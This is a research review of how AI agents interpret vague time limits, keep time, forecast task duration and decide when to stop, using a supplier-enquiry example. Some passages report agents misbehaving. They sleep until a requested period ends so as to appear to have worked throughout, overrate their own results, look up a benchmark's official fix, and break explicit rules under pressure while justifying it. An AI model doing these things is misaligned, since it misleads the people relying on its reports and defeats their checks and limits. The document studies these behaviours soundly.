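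Models may also use a word differently from how they define it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models attach words such as "possible" and "likely" to their answers, then compared the words with how often the answers were correct. In most of their tests, the words' usual human meanings usefully indicated accuracy. But when GPT-4o answered a set of school mathematics problems, those meanings predicted its errors worse than chance. A developer who asks a model what "promptly" means may therefore learn little about how quickly the agent will work.

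Even an exact number may not change what an agent does. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents reached more deals when every turn included a reminder to act with urgency than when every turn showed the time remaining. An agent could correctly conclude that the manager wants an answer within two hours and still not change how it works as the deadline approaches.

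## Whether agents can track time and work for as long as asked

An agent that has decided to answer within two hours must still notice when the two hours are up. A language model has no clock of its own, and it can't tell from reading and writing text how many seconds a token took. An agent can get the time from its surroundings, but agents differ greatly in how well they do this and in whether they keep working for as long as asked.

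### What a model can use in place of a clock

According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model learns from its training text how long many tasks take people, and a developer can put the current time in its input, but the model cannot observe its own speed or how long it has been writing. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 through a company's online service and 20 on a home computer, and the text would not show the difference. Some companies also sell the same model at several speeds.

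Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, found that 14 models generally agreed with people about which of two described events would feel longer, though the models' preferences were stronger. But knowing how people experience time doesn't tell an agent how long its own work has taken.

An agent has more information about time than a bare model, because its harness keeps adding to the transcript, the record of what the agent has written and received. Log files contain timestamps, file listings show when files last changed, and programs often print messages such as "Finished in 2.34s". Many agents can also run a command that returns the current time.

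Transcript length is also a rough guide to running time. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) compared 200 runs in each of two coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The number of events in the transcript correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The agents' own estimates, made afterwards, correlated slightly less with running time, at 0.86 and 0.48.

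An agent in the supplier task would misjudge how much time had passed if it relied on transcript length. After the agent emails the sales office, the harness may pause it until a reply arrives. The transcript then grows by one message whether the pause lasts ten minutes or all night.

The agent also has to remember to check the time. In *Why can't agents tell the time?* (2026), the developer behind the blog PHP Boy Scout describes an agent that reported using about 50 of its 90 minutes when only about four had passed. The developer suspects that it had added up guesses for each step, based on how long people take. In another session, the agent began by writing "started 08:43 UTC" and later gave its running time correctly. These are one person's anecdotes, but controlled experiments have found both kinds of behaviour.

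An agent may check the date and still fail to take it into account. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents old conversations in which a user had booked something for a particular date, such as a health check on 6 May. The user then returned, sometimes a month later, and asked how to plan the evening. The agents reliably looked up the date, and some wrote in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, yet many still told the user to prepare for it. The mistake disappeared when the researchers supplied both dates and stated that the appointment was over. TicToc, an earlier test of whether agents refresh old information, also found that timestamps alone were not enough. A harness that adds "40 minutes used, 20 left" will therefore probably help an agent more than one that adds only "10:40".

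### Estimating how long a task takes

Garikaparthi asked four models to forecast how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks, which included writing code, summarising documents and solving puzzles. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. These two models often predicted tens of seconds or minutes for work that took a few seconds. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually underestimated the time, and their forecasts had no significant relationship to the actual times.

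The models could easily tell which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, because the times often differed by a factor of two or more. On 26 pairs that Garikaparthi chose to be difficult, they did about as well as chance. GPT-5 was right on only two of the 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. Some of those pairs differed by less than a second, which would hardly matter in practice, but the result suggests that GPT-5 was judging by apparent difficulty.

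Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort reduced the median ratio of its forecast time to the actual time from 7.8 to 3.8. Garikaparthi attributes this to the work taking longer, and so coming closer to the forecast, rather than to better self-knowledge. An engineer who changes the effort setting can therefore change how long an enquiry takes without the model's forecast accounting for the change.

AgentTime studies the same question with newer agents and much longer tasks. It uses 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office software and research projects. The main experiments used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort. Each agent predicted how long it would take to do each task, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

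Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measure errors with a deviation factor, the typical ratio by which a time misses its target in either direction. For a task that takes 20 minutes, forecasts of 10 and 40 minutes both miss by a factor of 2, and a perfect forecast has a factor of 1. Fable's forecasts had a deviation factor of 2.6, Astra's 2.9 and Sol's 3.8. Most forecasts were too long, including 83% of Sol's. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

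Unlike older agents' forecasts, these rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. But an agent's average forecast can be right by luck. In the preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both forecast about an hour and a half for most of them. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked well informed, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and overestimated about fourfold.

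In another preliminary experiment, Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.1, forecast that tasks would take "a skilled human professional" about four times longer than itself, and Sol forecast about three times longer. To rebuild one especially large program, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. On short tasks, however, neither model expected to be faster than a person. An agent could therefore assume a human buyer's pace for a short supplier enquiry, even if it would allow itself much less time than a person on a big project.

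Looking back should be easier, since the transcript contains so many clues. For 23 finished tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its run had taken. With a tool that gave the elapsed time, the agents were almost exactly right. They also did well with only the transcript, and Sol's deviation factor was just 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's rose to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Leaving those out gave factors of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. (The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' encrypted reasoning, so the missing time cues may not explain the whole drop.)

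Garikaparthi's models had no time cues when they estimated how long finished tasks had taken, and some of their errors were larger. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for some agent tasks that had run for ten minutes. Together, the two studies suggest that agents are good at judging elapsed time when they have a record of it, but poor at it otherwise.

### Working for a requested time

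AgentTime's largest experiment tested duration-following, or working on a task for as long as instructed. The researchers added an instruction to each task, filling in a number and a unit of time: "Please work on this task for a full {N} {unit}." In a second sentence, they told the agent that its goal over that period was "to complete the task to the best of your ability".

Each agent did every task three times, in fresh sessions, with a different requested duration each time. Each duration was typically four times the next shortest, as in 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Across all tasks, the requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock and stop at any time, but a hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the task's longest requested duration.

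| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time (within 5% of the request) | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Deviation factor | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Slope within a task | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The slope measures how strongly the running time responds to the request. For runs of the same task,

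increase in running time = (increase in request)^slope

A slope of 1 means that an agent asked to run 16 times longer does so, while a slope of 0 means that the requested time makes no difference. Fable's slope is 0.24, so the same request would make it run about 1.9 times longer (16^0.24). If someone doubled the requested time, Fable would typically work about 18% longer and Astra about 87% longer.

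An agent can have a perfect slope of 1 and still be unpunctual. For example, if it always takes twice as long as requested, its slope is 1 but its deviation factor is 2. Comparisons also need to use runs of the same task, because the researchers set longer requests for harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Pooling all the tasks makes Fable's slope look much better, at 0.59.

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It overran 79% of the shortest requests, typically taking 1.8 times as long as asked. It stopped early on 89% of the longest ones, typically using three-tenths of the requested time. The instruction had more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one programming contest problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. Astra's misses were mostly small overruns, with a median of 1.15 times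 the requested time.

Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two models ran in Codex, so the harness could have caused the difference. To test this, the researchers ran Fable and Astra in each other's harness on 34 tasks. Fable's slope on these tasks was 0.07 in Claude Code and 0.23 in Codex, while Astra's was 0.78 in Claude Code and 0.92 in Codex. Changing the harness moved the slope by about 0.15, and changing the model moved it by about 0.7.

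The harness still affected punctuality. Astra was on time in 61% of its runs in Codex but 27% in Claude Code. Some of that drop may have come from the outside service used for the swapped runs.

In one of the swapped runs, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes, checked the clock "so I can pace this", and answered after 15 minutes. In both harnesses, Fable did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, then counted the requested time from that reading. Telling an agent its start time would correct the counting. The late first check is harder to fix from outside, because a harness can normally add a reminder only between steps, and ten minutes of thinking may be a single step.

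These results come from one run per request, with one wording and the highest effort setting. An agent configured to think less might stay within a 75-second limit much more easily.

### Whether stopping early is a fault

An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 punctual Astra runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question. Near the end, Astra was still making progress in 11 runs and re-checking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then used a sleep command to wait until the time was up. Sol did the same in 3 of its 13 punctual runs, while Fable was still making progress near the end of all four of its own. Re-checking can be useful, so only the sleeping is clear evidence of idle time.

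More time usually didn't improve the result. Agents scored higher when asked to work for the longest time than for the shortest on only 23% to 25% of tasks, depending on the agent, and scored the same on nearly two-thirds. Many tasks had little room for improvement. On one set of science questions, for example, the agents averaged between 86% and 96% correct across all the requested times. But extra time sometimes helped a lot. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

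Taken literally, an instruction to work for "a full hour" means an agent fails if it finishes early. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko doubt that users always want this. They suggest that people would prefer a fast answer to a factual question and the full period on open-ended work. If the manager allows an hour for the supplier enquiry and the supplier confirms the date after ten minutes, the agent has little use for the other fifty minutes. But if the manager wants a shortlist of alternative suppliers, the agent should keep searching even if it finds one acceptable firm in ten minutes.

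PHP Boy Scout argues for a minimum working time as well as a maximum. The developer gave an agent two hours to research a question so that it would look past its first conclusion, but it returned a finished report after 28 minutes. The developer has since built a tool that stops an agent from finishing in the first 80% of its time unless it records a good reason, such as having ruled out every alternative.

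Whether agents should be allowed to stop when they have finished also depends on whether they can tell that their work is complete. In AgentTime's preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their own work about 20 percentage points too high on average. Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50. Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, so it might work longer than necessary. If an agent says it is done ten minutes into a requested hour, it may be right, but the manager has reason to ask what it checked.

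Sleeping until the hour is up is harder to defend, because the manager waits just as long and may assume the agent worked the whole time. An agent that finishes early can deliver the answer, say how long it took, and offer to use the remaining time.

### From an exact time to a vague one

Nobody appears to have repeated AgentTime's main experiment with "promptly" or "don't spend too long" in place of an exact duration. The results for exact durations are still relevant, because an agent given a vague phrase has to choose an amount of time and then keep to it, which it cannot do reliably if it cannot keep to a stated limit such as "one hour".

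In the earlier invented example, an agent had to answer within 43 minutes to satisfy nine people in ten. If the agent aims for 43 minutes and overruns by Astra's deviation factor of 1.18, it takes about 51 minutes and still satisfies 86%. If it overruns by Fable's factor of 2.86, it takes just over 2 hours and satisfies 49%. A small timekeeping error hardly matters for a vague phrase, but a large one can make the agent too late for many people even when it interpreted the phrase sensibly. A manager who has waited 2 hours also cannot tell whether the agent aimed for 2 hours or aimed for 43 minutes and lost track of time.

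However, an agent that keeps time well can still misjudge how long it will run or how long a user wants it to work. Astra can keep close to an hour when asked to, but its forecasts of its own running time were still typically off by a factor of 2.9. An agent with excellent control of its time could also decide that "don't spend too long" allows three hours, and work for exactly that long.

AgentTime's instruction also differs from most vague limits because it asked agents to work for a full period, so finishing early counted as a miss. "Don't spend too long" sets only a maximum, so Fable's many early finishes would not break it, but its late runs would. Late runs were most common on the shortest requests, where Fable ran late 79% of the time, Sol 91% and Astra about 75%, and managers probably say "don't spend too long" mostly about small jobs. An instruction to take "at most five minutes"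 might have produced fewer overruns, but the researchers did not test one.

### Deadlines in a negotiation

Some deadlines require an agent to change what it does as time runs out. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate and had four, five or six minutes to agree on a contract. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the limit only at the start, and in 32% when every turn included the seconds remaining.

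The same agents reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was five to nine turns. So they could negotiate briefly, but they handled limits in turns much better than limits in seconds. They had no clock in these negotiations, but they knew the speaking rate and could have estimated much of the elapsed time from the length of the messages.

The researchers also told agents to work out, before each move, how much time had passed and how much was left. This table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

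| Model | Limit given once | Agents told to track time | Seconds remaining shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Telling an agent to keep track of time is therefore not a reliable substitute for a clock. Reasoning meant to help an agent manage its time can also use up that time. GPT-5 wrote so much reasoning before each message that its negotiations averaged only about 2.5 messages.

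These models are older than the ones in AgentTime, and there was no human comparison group. Still, the urgency reminder that worked better than the countdown contained no number. This is mildly encouraging for vague instructions, since it suggests that a repeated phrase can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent doesn't know how much time is left.

### Waiting for something to happen

Once the agent has emailed the supplier, more work won't make the reply come sooner, so being prompt means noticing the reply soon after it arrives. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measures this as reaction time, the delay between an event and the moment the agent finishes the task that depended on it. Microsoft Research developed the benchmark with a University of Florida researcher. It has 100 tasks in ten simulated web applications, such as email, calendars and share trading.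 A typical task is to watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches $520. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

Checking often costs money, and checking rarely causes delay. Suppose that the agent checks every *d* minutes, that each check costs *c*, that the reply will take about *T* minutes to arrive, and that each minute of delay costs the manager *w*. The agent makes about *T*/*d* checks, and the reply waits for half an interval on average, so

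expected cost = cT/d + wd/2

The combined cost of checking and delay is lowest when the time between checks is d = √(2cT/w), where *c* is the cost of a check, *T* is how long the reply should take and *w* is the cost of a minute's delay. If a check costs 5 cents, the reply should take 4 hours and a minute's delay costs the manager 10 cents, the agent should check about every 15 minutes. If the production line is about to stop and a minute's delay costs $1, it should check about every 5 minutes. On this view, "promptly" gives the agent information about *w*, and even a tenfold rise in the cost of delay justifies checking only about three times as often.

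The agents in SentinelBench did not pace themselves like this. One version of each agent had a sleep tool that could pause it for a chosen number of seconds, but it often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. The other version could describe the event it was waiting for. The harness then compared the page's text with an earlier copy every second and called the model only when something new appeared. These are the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested.

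| | Sleep tool, tasks up to 10 minutes | Waiting tool, tasks up to 10 minutes | Sleep tool, tasks up to 40 minutes | Waiting tool, tasks up to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 52 seconds | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

On the longer tasks, the sleep tool cost about $4 more and made the agent about 16 seconds faster when it succeeded. Those 16 seconds might be worth $4 to a share trader, but they would not be to a manager who needs a delivery date today. Whoever builds the harness chooses the tool, so two agents that use the same model and interpret "promptly" the same way could cost very different amounts to run.

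GPT-5.4 also gave up early more often with the sleep tool. It passed 70% of the tasks in which nothing happened, compared with 95% with the waiting tool. It sometimes ended the task by reporting that it had looked and found nothing, which Maldaner and colleagues count as a failure because the agent stopped watching. In the supplier task, telling the user at four o'clock that nobody has replied yet would be useful, as long as the agent keeps watching.

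The target events in SentinelBench are timed artificially, at random moments within a short window. A supplier's real replies arrive mostly in office hours, so a sensible agent would check for them less often at night. In *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues add that the tasks leave out events that pass quickly, such as a brief dip in a share price. An agent can still report a delivery date a minute late, but the same delay could let another buyer take a rival firm's last batch of parts.

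## What agents do when told to be quick or thorough

An agent that can tell how much time has passed still has to decide, after each step, whether to take another. It should stop sooner when told "don't spend too long" than when told "be thorough." Nobody appears to have given current agents the same tasks with each phrase and compared when they stopped. The nearest evidence comes from tests of urgent wording, the effort settings some developers offer, and research on how much of an agent's work is unnecessary.

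### When another step is worth taking

Ideally, an agent would take another step only if it expected the step to gain more than it cost. In the supplier enquiry, that means continuing while

V × Δp > c + w × t

Here V is what a wrong answer would cost the manager, Δp is how much the step raises the chance of a right answer, c is the price of the step, w is the cost of a minute's delay, and t is the number of minutes the step takes.

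Suppose that a wrong answer would cost $200, a minute's delay costs 50 cents, and a guess without any research would be right half the time. The agent could take four steps, in this order (all the figures are invented):

| Step | Chance of a right answer | Gain | Time | Price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the order record | Rises from 50% to 70% | $40 | 1 minute | $0.05 | $0.55 |
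| Read the supplier's and carrier's notices | Rises from 70% to 76% | $12 | 4 minutes | $0.20 | $2.20 |
| Email the sales office and wait for a reply | Rises from 76% to 96% | $40 | 60 minutes | $0.10 | $30.10 |
| Run twenty more web searches | Rises from 96% to 97% | $2 | 5 minutes | $1.00 | $3.50 |

Without either instruction, the agent should email the sales office and wait for a reply, but skip the web searches. "Don't spend too long" suggests that delay costs the manager more than the agent assumed. If a minute costs $1, waiting for the reply costs $60.10 and gains only $40, so the agent should answer after five minutes, with a 76% chance of being right. "Be thorough" suggests that a mistake would be expensive. If a wrong answer costs $500 and a minute still costs 50 cents, the searches cost $3.50 and gain $5, so the agent should run them.

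A manager can ask for both speed and thoroughness without contradiction. If a wrong answer costs $500 and each minute costs $1, the agent should wait for the reply, which gains $100, but skip the searches, which cost $6 and gain $5. Sending the estimated date first also lowers the cost of waiting, because the manager can start planning from it.

An agent deciding whether to continue should consider only what further work would require and what it would achieve. Having already worked for forty minutes isn't a reason to carry on. The agent also has to judge some steps together. Finding the sales contact's address is useless by itself, but the agent can't send the email without it.

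The agent has to guess how much a delay costs the user. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) values a user's waiting time at the mean US wage of $33.54 an hour, or about 56 cents a minute. At that rate, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost when OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra carried out tasks in a computer terminal. This probably overstates the cost of waiting for a manager who does other work in the meantime.

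The harm from delay doesn't always grow at a steady rate. If an answer is useless after a deadline, greater accuracy can't make up for missing it. In an experiment in *Late but Valuable* (2026), answers that used more than 400 tokens of thinking produced about ten times the gain of answers that used none, but none of them arrived within a 2.1-second deadline. About 97% of the answers without thinking did.

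### What urgent wording changes

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions, with and without an added sentence such as "I'm in a rush and need a quick answer to move forward!!!" The urgent sentence shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on hard science questions. Average accuracy barely changed on the first two sets and rose by about two percentage points on the science questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may have kept the models from exploring needlessly and making mistakes along the way, but they did not test this.

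These are small reductions for such insistent wording. At a constant writing speed, a 10% cut turns a 60-second answer into a 54-second one. One reason may be that the ordinary prompt for the mathematics questions already asked for an efficient solution. The models are old and answered single questions, so an agent with tools might react differently.

Wang and colleagues also point out that models may associate "quick" with "brief" without understanding that shorter text takes less time. When a model's only task is to write an answer, a brief answer is also a quick one. In the supplier enquiry, however, a shorter email won't make the sales office reply sooner, and an agent that checks for the reply only once a day isn't prompt, however little it writes.

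The same researchers tested four of the models in BombRush, a game in which the model has 300 simulated seconds to find a bomb on an 8-by-8 grid. Every token it writes uses up some of that time. For comparison, the models also looked for treasure with no time limit. All four wrote more per move when looking for the bomb, perhaps because the countdown gave them more to reason about. Llama 3.3 averaged 287 tokens per move with the bomb and 238 with the treasure. But Llama and another model, QwQ-32B, wrote less per move as time ran out.

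How often a model mentioned urgency was a poor guide to whether it acted on it. Llama mentioned the time pressure in 64% of its reasoning, but noted in only about 2% that shorter reasoning would save time. Qwen 2.5 hardly ever mentioned either, yet it was the most concise of the four models and found the bomb in 85% of its games, close to Llama's 89%.

Where and how often urgent words appear may also matter. In the timed negotiations described earlier, reminding agents at every turn to act with urgency worked better than a countdown. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* also tested repeating the total time allowed at every turn. This raised GPT-4.1's share of successful deals only from 40% to 47%, compared with 68% when the agents could see the seconds remaining, and it did not help GPT-5-mini. So repetition alone doesn't explain why the urgent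 reminder worked. Writing "don't spend too long" once, at the start of a long task, may have less effect than either reminder.

### Cutting the wrong corners

Agents told to be quick don't always distinguish searches that add little, which they can reasonably skip, from a one-minute check that could prevent a $5,000 mistake, which they should still do.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that store facts about their users. They gave eight models a professional task along with irrelevant memories of the user's private habits, such as a dislike of waiting. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels is no reason to choose "quick" over "comprehensive" checks before merging a large product catalogue. In the scenarios about speed, they looked for agents that skipped such checks or set shorter time limits for their tools.

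Across five kinds of preference, including speed and low cost, the memories led the models to choose worse values for 38% to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to maximize the effect, so these rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. Some scenarios also used similar words in the memories and the tool settings. When the researchers removed this overlap, the effect fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59% for GPT-5.4.

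A manager's "don't spend too long" is an instruction about the task, so an agent has much more reason to act on it than on a remark about novels. The instruction could also have more influence on settings the manager never meant to change. Dabas and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

Pressure can also make agents break explicit rules. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, had agents plan trips subject to requirements such as a budget. The agents broke more requirements when the task took over fifty steps or when their tools sometimes failed. Further tests included direct conflicts, such as a ban on flying when the traveller could meet the deadline only by air. The agents should have refused, but they often broke the rule to complete the task. More advanced reasoning made this worse, because models used it to justify the violation.

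The manager in the running example could create a similar conflict by telling the agent never to place an order without approval and then asking it to hurry. Even if a rival firm is about to sell its last batch of parts, the agent should still ask before buying them.

### How effort settings differ from words

The model reads a phrase such as "don't spend too long" along with the rest of its instructions, so it can interpret the phrase in light of the task. A reasoning-effort setting comes with no explanation and usually stays at the same level for every step.

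Sun and colleagues explain that developers also build these settings in different ways. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. Qwen3's reasoning can be cut off when it reaches a limit. "High" may therefore mean something quite different from one model to another.

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort levels on mathematics problems, science questions, terminal tasks and software repairs. The models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6-sol solved five terminal tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Much of this could be luck, because each model tried each terminal task only once per level.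 In separate repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as would be expected by chance.

The evidence on cost is clearer. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model had solved at every effort level, so extra effort could not improve the result. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the agent called the model about 28 times per task instead of 15. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. GPT-5.6-luna made about four times as many calls with no reasoning as with low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

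At higher effort, the agents also checked their own work more, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed, and looked harder for existing answers. In the original version of the software test, the project's history contained the official fix, and GPT-5.6-sol looked it up in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. Looking up the answer spoils a test, but the agent should look up the delivery date if someone at the company has already confirmed it.

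In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) gave two gpt-oss models six kinds of short reasoning problems at low, medium and high effort. The level made almost no difference to how much the models wrote on arithmetic, and only a modest difference on the other tasks. Hu and Wang infer that the effort setting acts as an upper limit, and that training determines how much of that limit the model uses. Sun and colleagues instead describe effort as more like a fixed multiplier on the amount of work.

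The two results are compatible if short problems rarely bring a model near its limit. An agent has many more chances to do extra work on a long task, and other developers' settings may not work like those of gpt-oss. The setting did not make a model good at matching its effort to the value of the task in either study. Someone who wants a quick answer to an easy question may therefore get a lot of extra work if the setting is high, and someone who wants a careful answer to a short question may get little more work than usual.

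An alternative is to start with low effort and increase it only when necessary. Sun and colleagues tried each task at the lowest effort first and repeated it at the highest only if an external check showed that the answer was wrong. On the terminal tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83% to 89% and cut its cost by 17%, compared with always using its highest effort. But the method benefited from a second attempt and a reliable check, and the manager may have no such check until the parts arrive or fail to arrive. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than random choice.

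### How much of the work is unnecessary

Extra effort eventually stops improving results. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 at four effort levels on customer service, software and general tool-use tasks. Going from low to high effort used another 0.99 million tokens across all the tasks and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million and brought no measurable improvement.

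To see which work was unnecessary, the researchers read a sample of agent transcripts and found four patterns. In the supplier enquiry, they might look like this:

- Restating: the agent copies out the manager's request before every search.
- Duplicate fetching: it opens the order record again although nothing has changed.
- Padding: it announces each search just before running it.
- Detours: it reads about a port strike that turns out not to affect the supplier.

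Zeng and colleagues call restating, duplicate fetching and padding strict waste, because an agent can generally leave them out without losing useful work. A detour may have been reasonable when the agent took it and prove unnecessary only in hindsight. An agent told not to spend too long can safely cut strict waste first. If it also avoids every detour, it will miss relevant facts, such as a strike that affects a supplier.

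A language model marked the waste in runs by six agent models. It classed about 18% of their output as waste, and detours made up the largest share for almost every model. The researchers then tested the markings by deleting restating and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning during its runs, before it chose each action:

| Reasoning deleted | Software tasks solved | General tool-use tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
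| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restating and padding (41% of reasoning on software tasks, 46% on tool use) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The deleted text was therefore largely unnecessary for choosing the next action. But Kimi K3 had already written it, and the rest of its reasoning may have depended on some of it. A model told to skip such text might therefore do worse. In a related test on tool-use tasks, deleting waste after the first turn reduced the success rate from 75% to 66%.

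Reasoning can also be useful without changing a task's outcome. At maximum effort, Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as much reasoning as at low effort, and the judging model still labeled about two-thirds of it useful. But 81% of the extra tokens between high and maximum effort went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

The same problem appeared when the researchers turned off internet access. Agents kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach the unavailable resources. They wrote much more, but the share marked as waste fell because each retry looked reasonable by itself. No single retry marks the point where persistence becomes waste, so an agent can avoid this problem only by considering the whole run as well as the next step.

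### Recognising a failing task

To decide whether to continue, an agent needs some idea of how much work remains and whether it is likely to succeed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* how well five models could estimate both on box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each model's complete runs, then replayed them to that model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. The resources were mostly tokens, but in the warehouse they were money, storage space and simulated weeks.

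In all 20 combinations of model and task, more estimates were too low than too high. Skill at a task did not guarantee good estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 72% of the software repairs, but its ranges contained the true figure only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant completed 58%, and its ranges contained the true figure 44% of the time.

The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. They mostly began predicting failure only in the last fifth of the run. If the agent has until noon to find another supplier, a warning at 11:50 may leave the manager too little time to act.

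Even late warnings can be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first prediction of failure would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the models sometimes predicted failure on tasks they would have completed. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask for a prediction at every turn. A manager might prefer a warning to an automatic stop, especially when a production line depends on the answer.

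This optimism is compatible with Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's finding that agents usually overestimate running times. *BAGEN* mostly measured tokens and other resources, while the running-time forecasts were in minutes, and an agent can overestimate one while underestimating the other. Suppose an agent expects to write 3,000 more tokens in five minutes, but actually writes 6,000 at 100 tokens a second. It needs twice as many tokens as it predicted but finishes in one minute, because it writes ten times faster than it expected.

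The two studies also used different models and tasks, and the running-time forecasts came before the work began, whereas *BAGEN* asked for new estimates throughout each run. Asking the same agents to estimate both tokens and minutes would show how much of the difference comes from misjudging speed. If that is the main cause, one agent could make both mistakes in the same enquiry. It might skip a one-minute check because it expects the check to take ten minutes, then start a search that uses twice as many tokens as it predicted.

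## When to act, when to ask and when to state an assumption

An agent can read the order record and all the manager's earlier messages and still not know whether "don't spend too long" allows five minutes or an hour. It can then ask, choose an interpretation without saying so, or go ahead and tell the manager what it has assumed. People who act for others have long faced this choice, and the law of agency, which governs their duties, covers it in some detail.

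### What the law asks of a human agent

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 1.01, an agent enters a fiduciary relationship by agreeing to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

Under Section 2.02, the agent may do what the principal's words designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook gives the example of a mechanic asked to repair some brakes, who doesn't need express permission to use a half-inch socket but is hardly authorised to open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Similarly, a human assistant with the manager's request could email the supplier's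 sales office without asking, but ordering the part from a rival firm would go beyond a request to find something out.

Under the same section, a reasonable reading follows what the agent knows the principal means by a word. If the agent doesn't know, the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the duty to the principal. So an assistant who knows that this manager uses "promptly" to mean before lunch can't rely on what other managers mean by it. The test applies at the time the agent decides how to act, so later events don't turn a sensible reading into a breach. But the principal can add instructions at any time. If the manager mentions at 10:30 that a customer is on the phone, the assistant has to reconsider what "promptly" allows.

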